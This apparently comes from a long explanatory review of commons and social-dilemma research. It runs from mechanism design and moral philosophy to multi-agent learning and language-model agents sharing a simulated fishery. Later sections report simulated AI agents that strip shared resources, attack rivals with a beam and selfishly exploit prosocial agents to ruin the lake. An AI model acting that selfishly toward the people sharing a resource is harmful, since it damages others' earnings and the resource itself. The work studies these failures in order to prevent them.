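George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if everyone must consent to a shared project, the chance that a group pays for it tends to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows the project could make them all better off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may be one reason why English villages drained marshes and enclosed open fields much earlier than French villages, which, unlike English ones, needed unanimous consent.

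People can also benefit from an agreement without joining it. In Baliga and Maskin's model, five communities benefit about equally from cleaner air, and each would gain 60 per cent more by letting the other four clean up than by joining them. No agreement survives, and the communities cut pollution by only a twenty-fifth of the best amount.

In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) applies Myerson and Satterthwaite's result to insulation, which the landlord pays for but lowers the tenant's bills. Policymakers cannot meet all their goals for such a deal at once, so they need to decide which one to give up and how much of a loss to accept.

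### Asking for less than a dominant strategy

One option is to give up dominant strategies, so that each user's best choice depends on what the others do. Zhong and Angeli note that mechanisms that rely only on a Nash equilibrium can balance the budget and still get users to join voluntarily.

Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published the best-known mechanism of this kind in 1977. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla want a guard for the pasture who costs 30 a day. They ask for 5, 4 and 3 days, and the guard works for all 12. Each pays a third of the cost, or 120, plus a surcharge that grows with the gap between their own request and the average of the other two, minus a rebate that grows with the gap between the other two requests. With a surcharge of moderate strength, Anna pays 123, Ben 114 and Carla 123. These payments add up to the full cost of 360 because the surcharges and rebates always cancel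 out.

At those requests, an extra day of guarding would cost Anna 16, Ben 10 and Carla 4. Anna would pay more because her request is already above the others, and Carla less because asking for more would bring hers closer to them. The three charges add up to 30, the true cost of a day. If each herder's charge equals what an extra day is worth to them, nobody wants to change their request and the group has bought the right amount of guarding.

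People still have to find that equilibrium. When Yan Chen and Charles Plott tested the mechanism in the laboratory in 1996, groups settled near the equilibrium much more reliably when the surcharge was strong, although in theory any positive surcharge is enough.

Hal Varian's **compensation mechanism** (1994) is another option when users know one another's costs but the regulator doesn't. Suppose Ben's cattle foul the stream that Carla drinks from. Each names a price per animal. Ben pays the price Carla names, Carla receives the price Ben names, and Ben pays a penalty if the two prices differ.

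Carla can't raise her compensation by naming a high price, because her price only affects how many animals Ben keeps. If Ben's price more than covers the damage, she wants more animals in the stream, so she names a lower price. Ben then lowers his price to avoid the penalty. The prices settle only when they equal the damage that the last animal does.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the mechanism lets each player offer to pay the other for cooperating. If a player gains 1 from overuse and the neighbour loses 3, the neighbour can secure cooperation by offering slightly more than 1, and comes out nearly 2 ahead. When James Andreoni and Varian tested this in 1999, cooperation roughly doubled, from about a quarter of choices to about half, though self-interested players who thought the game through would have cooperated every time.

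Baliga and Maskin describe a harsher method that lets users challenge each other's reports. Suppose Anna says her place is worth 4, and Ben, who knows its true value, says 10. The regulator fines Anna 50 and offers her a place for 7. If she takes it, Ben was right and receives 50. If she refuses, he was wrong and also pays 50. Ben therefore challenges false reports but not true ones, so Anna tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

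Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening tested this type of mechanism in a 2021 paper and found that the large fines led people to retaliate against justified challenges. An honest Anna would also lose 50 if Ben challenged her out of spite or by mistake.

### When only the total is visible

Sometimes the authority can't see what each user does. When fertiliser washes into a lake from farms on every side, an inspector can measure the pollution in the water but can't tell whose field it came from. Kathleen Segerson proposed in 1988 that each polluter should pay a charge based on the total pollution.

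On the five-herder pasture, suppose the authority can count the animals but can't tell who owns them. It charges every herder 48 for each animal above 60 in the whole herd, and pays every herder 48 for each animal below 60. A herder who adds a thirteenth animal gains 47 and pays 48, as under the ordinary charge. Each herder therefore keeps 12 animals, the total is 60, and nobody pays or receives anything.

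If one herder keeps 20 animals anyway, the herd is 68 and each of the five herders owes 384. That herder earns 656 instead of 720, but the other four drop to 240 each, although they did nothing wrong.

If the herders can talk to each other, they can exploit the payments for staying under 60. Removing one animal costs the group almost nothing and brings in 240, or 48 for each of the five. The herders would do best to clear the pasture and collect 14,400 from the authority, four times what the grass can yield. Charging for animals above 60 without paying for staying below it removes that temptation. François Cochard, Marc Willinger and Anastasios Xepapadeas compared the two versions in a laboratory experiment published in 2005. The charge on its own worked well, while the version with payments did worse than no policy.

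Segerson's charge deals with the problem that the authority cannot see what each user does, but not with the problem that it does not know what grazing is worth to them. The authority still needs to know that the right herd is 60 and the right charge is 48.

### Sharing just enough

Users who can sign binding contracts may be able to solve the problem by giving each other a share of their earnings. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out the smallest share users would have to give up to make holding back a dominant strategy.

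Each of the two players gains 1 by overusing and makes the other lose 3. Suppose each promises the other a quarter of their earnings. A player who overuses then keeps 0.75 of the gain but receives 0.75 less from the other, and so ends up no better off. If they promise even slightly more than a quarter, overusing leaves a player worse off.

Larger groups have to share more of their earnings when each player's acts harm everyone else. If three people play and the loss of 3 falls equally on the other two, each can keep at most 60 per cent of their earnings. With a hundred players, each can keep only about 3 per cent, because each bears so little of the damage. But if the players stand in a ring and each harms only the next, everyone can keep 75 per cent, however many players there are, by sharing only with the person whose acts affect them. Farms along a canal are close to this case, because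 wasting water mostly hurts the next farm down.

A pasture is more like the group of a hundred. If the five herders can choose only between 12 animals and 20, then by the same calculation each can keep about 23 per cent of their earnings and must give away the other 77. Pooling everything, as the New Jersey fishing cooperative did, would leave them 20 per cent each, so the minimal contract lets them keep only slightly more. Herders who could choose any number would keep just under 13 animals each on these terms, which is close to the best herd.

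Willis and colleagues say such contracts require players who can make binding agreements, value the same currency equally and act rationally. In some games, a player who expects the others to hold back anyway has no reason to sign. The calculation also becomes unmanageable in large groups without a simple structure. It took a laptop 86 seconds for 17 players, and the time roughly tripled with each extra player. A contract that works for its members can also hurt everyone else, as when firms agree not to compete. On a real pasture, the herders would also have to see each other's earnings, so hidden income would replace hidden animals as the problem.

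In the scheme of Morri and colleagues, a coordinator steers users' beliefs about one another without using payments. To choose these beliefs, the coordinator needs to know how each user's payoff changes with everyone's actions, which the herders may hide. In a second version, it only gives each user a target payoff, and the user works out a belief that fits it.

The coordinator still needs the users' payoff functions to calculate the targets, and Morri and colleagues leave open how it could manage without them. In their simulations with up to 50 players, the second version always found a solution when the players differed, whereas the first sometimes failed in the larger groups. Unlike the simulated players, which were equations, real herders could test the belief and find it false.

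### A rule learned by computer

All these designs start from a theory of how people will behave. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) instead had a computer learn how people behave from those who had played the game, then search for a rule that suited them.

The game begins with a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager hands out some or all of the pool to four players, who decide how much to give back. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, but the pool cannot hold more than 200. If the manager hands out everything, each player gets 50. To refill the pool, each has to return about 36 and keep 14, but a selfish player keeps all 50.

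Koster and colleagues collected several hundred games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained another network to act as manager for these virtual players, rewarding it for the total that the players took home. They tested this manager on new groups of people over 40 rounds, with 40 groups for each rule.

| How the manager divides the pool | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Of those, games with all four players still active |
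|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | All |
| In proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | None |
| Half by each method | 30% | All |
| By the learned rule | 65% | More than half |

Under equal shares, free riders lived off the others until the pool ran out. Shares proportional to what each player returned protected the pool but permanently excluded some players, because anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next and so had nothing to return. Often one player ended up with the whole pool, which preserved it as a single owner preserves a pasture.

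The learned rule produced a total about 150 per cent greater than the proportional rule did and divided it more equally, although it was trained only to maximise the total. It was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It cut off players who gave nothing back, usually for only one to five rounds, and then gave them a larger share to draw them back in. This is much closer to the small penalties in Ostrom's villages than to grim trigger.

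The network's decisions were hard to explain to players, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple formula that behaves in much the same way. The manager divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The proportion divided equally is the fraction of the pool that is full, raised to the power of 22. When the pool is full, at 200 units, the manager divides everything equally. At 190 units, it divides about a third equally, and at 180, about a tenth. Below 150, almost everything depends on what each player last returned.

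In a second experiment, the formula did about as well as the network and divided the earnings more equally. A retrained network later beat the formula on total earnings but again divided them less equally. Players preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand. Some of that preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but described only the network's goal.

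In the last experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings under the retrained network rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell, so the network's advantage did not come only from the players' inexperience.

Unlike most regulators, the manager controlled the whole resource, handed out every unit and saw exactly what each player returned. Herders and fishers, by contrast, help themselves. All the players came from Britain and the United States, and they couldn't talk to each other, which was the easiest remedy in many of the earlier experiments. The computer discovered how people respond to being cut off and let back in, a kind of private information that a regulator can't get by asking.

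## Can the users' own aims be changed instead of their incentives?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit divided the solutions to a social dilemma into political and psychological ones. A political solution changes people's situation by making the selfish choice impossible or unprofitable, as fences, quotas and fines do. A psychological solution changes the people instead. They might become trustworthy enough to keep their promises, or reluctant to be free riders. They might follow Kant and do only what they could rationally want everyone to do, or they might care more about each other.

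Parfit thought changing people's aims was often better than a political solution, partly because someone who wants to hold back does not need to be monitored. He admitted that situations are usually easier to change than people. But campaigning for a tax or organising a guard runs into the second-order free-rider problem, so entirely selfish people may never reach a political solution.

### Herders who care about each other

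Suppose each of the five herders values a coin earned by a neighbour at half a coin of their own. Each then grazes 15 animals. A sixteenth would bring its owner 29 coins, after subtracting the loss on the owner's other fifteen. It would cost the neighbours 60 coins between them, which the owner counts as 30, so the owner doesn't add it.

| Weight on each neighbour's earnings | Animals on the pasture | Total surplus |
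|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2,000 |
| A tenth | 94 | 2,460 |
| A half | 75 | 3,375 |
| Full | 60 | 3,600 |

Partial concern for others recovers 1,375 of the 1,600 that selfish herders lose by overgrazing. But Parfit pointed out that people who give their own interests no weight at all can also face a dilemma. Five such herders would each keep no animals, to leave more grass for the rest, and the pasture would yield nothing.

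Altruism is much less robust when only some people have it. Suppose four herders value everyone's earnings as much as their own and the fifth is selfish. The fifth keeps 60 animals and the other four keep none. An altruist who added one animal would earn 59 and cost the fifth herder 60, so none of them adds any. The pasture still yields its maximum of 3,600, but the selfish herder gets all of it.

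Half-hearted altruists still earn something, but they do badly. When four of them share a pasture with one selfish herder, the selfish herder keeps about 43 animals, while the other four keep about 9 each and earn 367 each. They would have earned 400 each if all five had been selfish.

### Does conscience breed itself out?

Hardin thought this kind of disadvantage would add up over generations. If a government appeals to people to have fewer children, those who respond will leave fewer descendants than those who don't. If children take after their parents in this respect, conscience becomes rarer. Hardin said it made no difference whether the trait passed through genes or upbringing, and he applied the argument to every commons. He also thought such appeals imply that anyone who obeys is a simpleton for standing aside while others help themselves.

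The argument assumes that people with a conscience are as likely as anyone else to share a commons with people who have none. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) models what happens without that assumption. In the model, people inherit their preferences, meet in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. Preferences whose holders earn more become more common.

The preferences that survive in their model are those of a type they call **homo moralis**. Such a person considers both what an action would earn given what others are actually doing and what it would earn if everybody did the same. The degree of morality is the weight on the second consideration, from 0 for a purely selfish person to 1 for a strict Kantian. Evolution favours a degree of morality equal to the extent to which people tend to interact with others of their own type. *Evolution and Kantian morality* (Alger and Weibull,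 2016) extended the result to groups of any size.

On the pasture, herders with a degree of morality of one half also keep 15 animals each and earn 675. Suppose a few newcomers arrive who keep 20 each. If they scatter at random, a newcomer almost always shares a pasture with four of the original herders. Each animal is then worth 40, so the newcomer earns 800 and Hardin is right. Now suppose the newcomers cluster, so that each of a newcomer's four companions has an even chance of being a newcomer too. A newcomer's pasture then carries 90 animals on average, worth 30 each, and the newcomer earns an average of 600. Newcomers who kept any number other than 15 would also earn less than 675 on average.

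People often meet others with similar values, because they tend to deal with relatives and neighbours and to learn their values from the same people. A closed village such as Törbel was probably a better setting for conscience than a port full of strangers. If people mix at random, though, selfishness wins in this model too. How people mix may also change over time. Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, let the degree of sorting evolve along with cooperation and found that only complete sorting or none lasts in the long run, which leaves little room for partial morality to be stable.

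A small degree of morality may be enough to explain ordinary behaviour. In one experiment, about half the subjects accepted 375 instead of 400 so that somebody else would get 750 instead of 400. Alger and Weibull show that a degree of morality of about 0.15 would explain a gift of that size. Herders with the same degree of morality would together keep about 91 animals and earn about 2,645, so they would still need other remedies.

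A strict Kantian also does better against a selfish neighbour than a complete altruist does. The Kantian herder keeps 12 animals, the number that would be best if all five herders kept it, whatever the others do. Four Kantians beside a selfish herder with 36 animals earn 432 each, a third of what the selfish herder earns but slightly more than the 400 they would earn if everyone were selfish.

### Cooperating only with your own kind

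In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that even self-interested people have a reason to become trustworthy. A **constrained maximiser** keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with people who are disposed to keep it too, and otherwise does whatever is best for themselves. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever breaking it is to their advantage. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, becoming a constrained maximiser is rational because it brings the most that anyone can in practice get from dealing with similar people, and once someone has become one, it is rational to behave like one.

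The argument depends on how well people can judge whether others will keep an agreement. Suppose two herders share the pasture and agree to keep 30 animals each instead of 40. Each earns 1,800 if both keep the agreement and 1,600 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that herder earns 2,000 and the other earns 1,500.

Suppose half of all herders are constrained maximisers, and when two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time. When they misjudge each other, both keep 40. A constrained maximiser who mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained one earns only 1,500. Constrained maximisers still earn more on average if this happens in fewer than 32 per cent of their meetings with straightforward maximisers. If only one herder in ten is a constrained maximiser, the mistake has to happen in fewer than about 12 per cent of such meetings. Gauthier's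 similar calculation implies that trustworthy people do worst when they are rare.

Parfit (2001) objected that people would do even better by appearing trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably. That may be true in a village but seems much less likely between strangers who never meet.

Parfit also denied that a useful disposition makes the resulting acts rational. In *Reasons and Persons*, a man facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though his acts under its influence are not. In the same way, it could be rational to become a person who keeps promises but irrational to keep a particular one. For the herders, it is enough that the disposition exists and their neighbours recognise it.

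### What if everyone did the same?

The economist John Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, proposed changing how people choose instead of what they want. In his theory, a set of choices is in equilibrium if nobody would want everyone to multiply their contribution by the same number. A herder on the overstocked pasture asks what would happen if all five cut their herds by 40 per cent, from 20 animals to 12. The herder would earn 720 instead of 400, so 20 each is not a Kantian equilibrium. Keeping 12 each is an equilibrium, because no further change by the same proportion in every herd would help anyone.

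Roemer argues that cooperation therefore doesn't need altruism, because ordinary self-interested preferences are enough if people optimise in this way. He has also proved that these equilibria are efficient under fairly general conditions. *Kantian Categorical Imperative and Dynamic Games of Common-Property Resource Exploitation* reaches a similar conclusion for a renewable resource. In its model, people are still in an ordinary Nash equilibrium but have moral scruples, which can keep the use of the resource efficient at every moment.

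Kantian reasoning doesn't always lead to full cooperation. Roemer (2006), in *Kantian Allocations*, found that in a prisoner's dilemma it does so only if the rewards for cooperating are large enough. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other player 0. If each randomly defects a quarter of the time, each averages 3.25, so two Kantians would choose this over always cooperating.

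On the pasture, Roemer's rule fixes the total number of animals but not who owns them. Suppose one herder has 40 animals and four others have 5 each. This satisfies the rule, because changing all the herds by the same proportion would lower everyone's earnings. Yet the small herders earn 300 each, less than the 400 they would get if everyone were selfish. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) avoids this by redefining what it means to act alike: people do so if their choices together divide the gain over the uncooperative outcome equally or in proportion. With equal shares, each herder would earn the original 400 plus 320, so nobody could end up worse off than under selfish behaviour.

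The rule also fails when some herders are selfish. Kantian herders will accept only a total of 60, so a selfish herder will take all 60 places, just as with complete altruists. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, found a way to avoid this in a game where two people pay into a shared project. If the Kantian imagines scaling both contributions in full, the selfish player comes out ahead. If the Kantian instead imagines scaling only what each gives beyond the selfish amount, the selfish player's extra contribution is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the Kantian gives nothing extra either. Two Kantians using this rule still reach the best outcome.

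This works because the selfish player gives the same amount whatever the other does. A selfish herder grazes more when the neighbours hold back, so the trick doesn't carry over directly. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) shows that the problem is general. Relabelling the choices without changing anyone's payoffs leaves a Nash equilibrium as it was but can change a Kantian one. So people who agree to ask "what if everyone did that?" also have to agree on what counts as doing the same thing.

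### Writing the aim into a machine

People rarely change their aims on request, but a designer can choose what a program tries to maximise. The aim may be a formula or, for a language model, a written instruction to consider others.

The obvious aim is to make every program maximise the group's total, but the total doesn't show which program caused a change. With 100 animals on the pasture, a program that removes one raises the total from 2,000 to 2,079. But if another program adds an animal at the same time, the total stays at 2,000 and the first program gets no signal that its removal helped.

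David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, working at NASA around 2000, developed a better signal, now known as the **difference reward**. Each program receives the group's total minus what the total would have been without that program. Suppose a herder has x animals and the other four have S between them. The reward is

(S + x)(120 − S − x) − S(120 − S) = x(120 − S − x) − xS.

The first term on the right is the herder's own profit. The second is the damage to the others, because x extra animals lower the value of each of the other S animals by x. If each herder keeps 12 animals, the reward is 720 − 576, or 144.

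A herder who pays the Pigouvian charge of 48 per animal also ends up with 144. With the program, no money changes hands, because the reward is only a number that guides it, and its owner keeps the whole 720. In the example with 100 animals, a program that removed one would also raise its reward by 41, even though the group's total would not change.

The reward is largest when x is 60 − S, so the total herd ends up at 60. The programs still have to learn to reach that total, and they will overshoot if they all make the full adjustment at once. If each starts with 20 animals, the others have 80 in total, so every program would cut its own herd to zero. In the next round the pasture would be empty, and every program would bring 60 animals, or 300 in all. If each instead removes a tenth of the amount by which the total exceeds 60, the total herd goes from 100 to 80, then 70, then 65, and settles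 at 60.

The designer also has to calculate what the pasture would yield without each program. This is easy when each animal is worth 120 minus the number of animals in the herd, but much harder for a real fishery. Difference rewards don't protect anyone from a program with other aims, since one selfish program among four that have them would again take all 60 places.

In the first experiments with learning programs, or agents, in a simulated commons, the designers left the agents' aims selfish. Pérolat and colleagues (2017) trained agents to collect apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby, and not at all once a patch was bare. The agents could fire a beam that removed another agent for a while. At first they moved about at random and did little damage. Then they learned to collect quickly and stripped the patches. Later they learned to use the beam on each other, which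 left fewer agents collecting and let the apples recover. Where walls made a patch easy to defend, some agents kept it for themselves, so the apples lasted but a few agents got most of them.

Hughes and colleagues (2018) changed their agents' aims by taking away some reward when an agent earned less than others, a rough form of envy, or more than others, a rough form of guilt. In the apple game, envy helped most, because envious agents used the beam on those who took too much. Guilt worked better in another game, where apples grew only if some agents spent time cleaning a river.

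More recent work gets agents to cooperate without changing their aims. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025), Duque and colleagues trained each agent to account for how its behaviour affects what the others learn. These agents cooperated in a version of the apple game and were harder to exploit. They resemble herders who hold back because they expect their neighbours to respond.

### Owners choose their agents' aims

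A designer who owns all five agents can give them aims that suit the whole group. If each herder owns one agent, choosing its aims becomes another game. Suppose one owner shows the others an agent that will keep 60 animals whatever happens. That owner then earns 720 and the others earn 144 each, just as if the owner had arrived first with 60 animals.

All five owners can try something similar. Suppose each can add a fixed bonus per animal to what their agent tries to maximise, and the agents can see one another's bonuses. If only one owner adds a modest bonus, that owner earns more because the other agents keep fewer animals. In equilibrium, every owner chooses a bonus of about 18. The agents keep about 23 animals each, or 115 in all, and each owner earns about 107. Each owner would have earned 400 if the agents had maximised their owners' actual earnings.

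Visible aims can also help, if agents can respond to them. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A program that cooperates only with programs like itself is a constrained maximiser, and other programs can confirm this by reading its code.

A simpler kind of agent cooperates with everybody, but Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, found that its use can die out. In their model, selfish people and conditional cooperators meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral" agent that can only cooperate or one that can also defect, and both players can see which kind the other has chosen.

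In one version, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. Without the agents, they will cooperate only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. If only 40 per cent are, everybody defects and earns 1.

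Moral agents change this, because a conditional cooperator who meets one knows that cooperation is safe. According to Ao and Wu's formulas, 70 per cent of conditional cooperators choose a moral agent. On average, conditional cooperators now earn about 1.3 and selfish people about 2.1. Both groups are better off, but selfish people gain more, so selfishness spreads. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards one in six, where nobody uses a moral agent. Without the agents, the share would have stayed at 40 per cent.

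This repeats Hardin's argument about conscience and, like his, depends on people being unable to choose whom they deal with. Ao and Wu also let people refuse a match after seeing the other's agent. One equilibrium is then for everyone to use a moral agent and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. All of them earn 3, and selfishness has no advantage. But the right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome, because other equilibria still favour the selfish.

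### A mediator for the choice of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that a mediator should step in when owners choose their AI agents, before the agents meet. The mediator could be a regulator or a platform that hosts the agents.

In their first example, two firms send agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but shifts bargaining power towards the second firm. In equilibrium both firms use cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models but earn 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second firm earns slightly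 less.

A mediator, such as a platform, can also promise payments that it never has to make. Suppose two firms both gain if their agents use the same message format, but each prefers a different one. The platform can promise a large bonus to any firm that uses plain language while the other uses the structured format. Each firm then does best by using plain language whatever the other does, so both use it and the platform pays nothing.

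Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediation with records of language models bargaining with each other. Two owners each chose one of 13 models, and the payoffs were the models' average results against each other. Restricting the owners to one company's models raised their combined payoff in equilibrium by about 11 per cent, but only when Madmon and Tennenholtz excluded one of that company's older models. With it included, there was a second equilibrium worse than having no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving vouchers to owners who followed the advice, raised the combined payoff by about 30 per cent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original payoff.

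These gains come from equilibria calculated with recorded averages, and no real owners took part. The mediator must also know the payoffs well enough to choose the right restriction, as the older model shows. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that markets may sometimes correct themselves and that a badly chosen rule could do harm or discourage new designs. They want research into when mediation is needed, and suggest requiring that mediation leave nobody worse off.

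A platform could keep the herd on the pasture at 60 by offering only agents trained on difference rewards, but it would have to host all five agents. If four owners accepted the restriction and the fifth brought a selfish agent from elsewhere, that owner would get the whole 3,600.

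## What do language-model agents do when they share a resource?

The programs in the last section had goals written as formulas. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can be given its goal in a sentence, or no goal at all, and has to work out how much to take from a written description of the situation. Since 2024, researchers have put groups of language-model agents in charge of shared resources, mostly in versions of one simulation.

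### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then the catches become public and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, they never recover. A run lasts up to twelve months. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

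The five agents can safely catch 10 tons each a month, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. Even a selfish agent has little reason to empty the lake in the first month. If the other four take 10 tons each, it could take the remaining 60, but it would catch 120 over the year by taking 10 a month as they do.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen language models, and most of them used up the shared resource. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all twelve simulated months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Many of the others didn't get past the first month or two.

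Agents seem to overuse shared resources more from ignorance than from greed. When a model had to choose a catch on its own, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Scores on that test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models in how long their groups lasted. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit, and groups survived four months longer on average. The warning was based on the moral question "what if everybody did that?", but it also gave the sustainable limit, so part of the benefit may be that the agents no longer had to calculate it.

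Talking also helped, since agents overused the resource about 22 per cent more without it. But when a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

Those results are now dated. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishing version and found that GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months in every run. This doesn't contradict the 53.3 per cent, because they used only three runs per model and left out the other two versions, which were harder. The smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but lasted the year when given the extra sentence.

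Newer models usually sustain a shared resource when it is plentiful and the agents are equals, but some still fail. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), groups of GPT-5 and groups of o3 kept a shared pool of money going in all five of their runs, while groups of o4-mini did so in two. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a well-stocked lake where each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. In 72.5 per cent of runs, the fishery reached the twelfth round with at least one agent still in the game.

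### Rules that leave something out

Competent agents can still ruin a shared resource, and Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that better rules can't fully solve this problem. They draw on the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that can't cover everything that might happen.

Suppose the five herders' pasture has wet years and dry years, equally often. In a wet year an animal is worth 120 minus the total herd, as before, and the best herd is 60. In a dry year it is worth 80 minus the herd, and the best herd is 40. The herders can see the weather, but the rule can't depend on it. The fixed limit that earns the most on average is 10 animals per herder. The pasture then earns 3,500 in wet years instead of 3,600, and 1,500 in dry years instead of 1,600. Herders who cared only about the group's total would need no limit, because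 they would keep 60 animals in wet years and 40 in dry years.

The theorem generalizes this. A rule has to treat situations alike if it can't distinguish between them, even if they call for different behaviour. Huang and colleagues assume that, whatever rule the designer picks, selfish agents would depart from the best choices in some situations. Under that assumption, every rule loses some welfare on average. Agents who give enough weight to the group's total welfare can reach the best outcome, provided they can observe the differences that the rule can't take into account.

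The proof is short because it relies mostly on its assumption, and being unable to tell situations apart doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. Suppose the authority charges each herder, for every animal, the number of animals the other four own. In a wet year the other herders have 48 between them, and a herder who pays 48 an animal keeps 12. In a dry year they have 32, and a herder who pays 32 keeps 8. The rule for setting the charge doesn't refer to rain, but it produces the best herd in both kinds of year because the number of animals the other herders keep depends on the rain.

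Huang and colleagues accept that their assumption fails when a contract can cover everything or impose unlimited payments. They prove that it holds when breaking the agreement leaves the same evidence as keeping it, or when the gain from cheating exceeds the largest available penalty. The theorem is therefore most relevant to hidden acts and weak penalties, which are fairly common in practice. For example, a herder who is rarely caught and can pay at most 720 faces a weak penalty.

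### The 60-point gap

Huang and colleagues tested the hidden-act case with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Two copies of a model read the payoffs and a story, such as one about rival companies deciding whether to enforce safeguards on their AI services. Each copy chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, but no contract could depend on that effort.

In one game that meets their conditions, two firms earn 12 each if both cooperate and work hard. If one slacks, it earns 14 and the other earns 9. If both slack, they earn 8 each, and if both work hard at competing, they earn nothing. A contract can force the firms to cooperate, but it can't stop them from slacking.

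Some pairs had no contract. Others negotiated an agreement in ordinary language, which nobody enforced. A third group also negotiated, and a separate model turned each agreement into a program that could fine a player, move payoffs between players or override a choice. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some had instructions to maximise the group's total, and others had no instructions about aims. The table gives the percentage of prisoner's dilemmas that ended in the best possible outcome for the pair, averaged over the five models.

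| Agents' instructions | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| No aim given | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Even with an enforced contract, selfish pairs reached the best outcome about 60 percentage points less often than prosocial pairs. In an assurance game, where cooperating is best if the other player does too, the gap was 68 points. As the theorem predicts, the gap shrank in the plain version of both games, which had no hidden effort. It was 16 points there and could have been due to chance.

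The 60 points measure how often pairs reached the best possible outcome, though, so a pair with one slacker in the example above counts as a failure even though it earns 23 out of a possible 24. Measured in payoffs, the losses are smaller but still real. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish pairs with an enforced contract earned 63 per cent of what prosocial pairs earned without one, and in the assurance game they earned 87 per cent.

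Without a contract, agents with no stated aim (the middle row of the table) mostly behaved selfishly. Huang and colleagues used each model's play in the simpler games to estimate how much weight it put on the group, and the estimate was close to zero for every model except GPT-4o. Once these agents had made an agreement, they largely kept it, including the part nobody could check, whether or not a program enforced it. Laboratory players behaved much the same way when they kept promises made face to face. The prompt may also be part of the reason, since one that Huang and colleagues print tells agents to honour their commitment.

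They also ran 900 games in the GovSim fishery, varying the number of prosocial agents from none to five. With five, the total catch was about 120 tons higher, out of a possible 600, and the fish stock lasted four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons. Enforced contracts added nothing, and they lowered the catch by 28 tons in the version where the fish grew at a known rate.

The theorem doesn't explain that last result. With a known growth rate, the agents could have written the perfect contract of 10 tons each. Instead they set limits that were far too strict, and they renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which the contract was provably wasteful. In one set of five runs the lake always survived, but in three of them each agent was catching only about one ton.

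One objection to the prosocial results is that the agents were prompted to be prosocial. Under the fishery prompt, an agent that caught 10 fish while the others caught 40 would get a reward of 50. Two agents with that instruction face no dilemma, so the result mostly confirms that models can follow it. Huang and colleagues suggest training prosocial aims into models instead, which would be a harder and more interesting test.

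The second objection is that selfish agents can exploit altruistic ones, a problem that recurs throughout this subject. Huang and colleagues report that a single selfish agent can ruin the lake, and that it gains most when it has no selfish rivals. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for a prosocial aim before agreeing to deal with each other.

### Good agents in large groups

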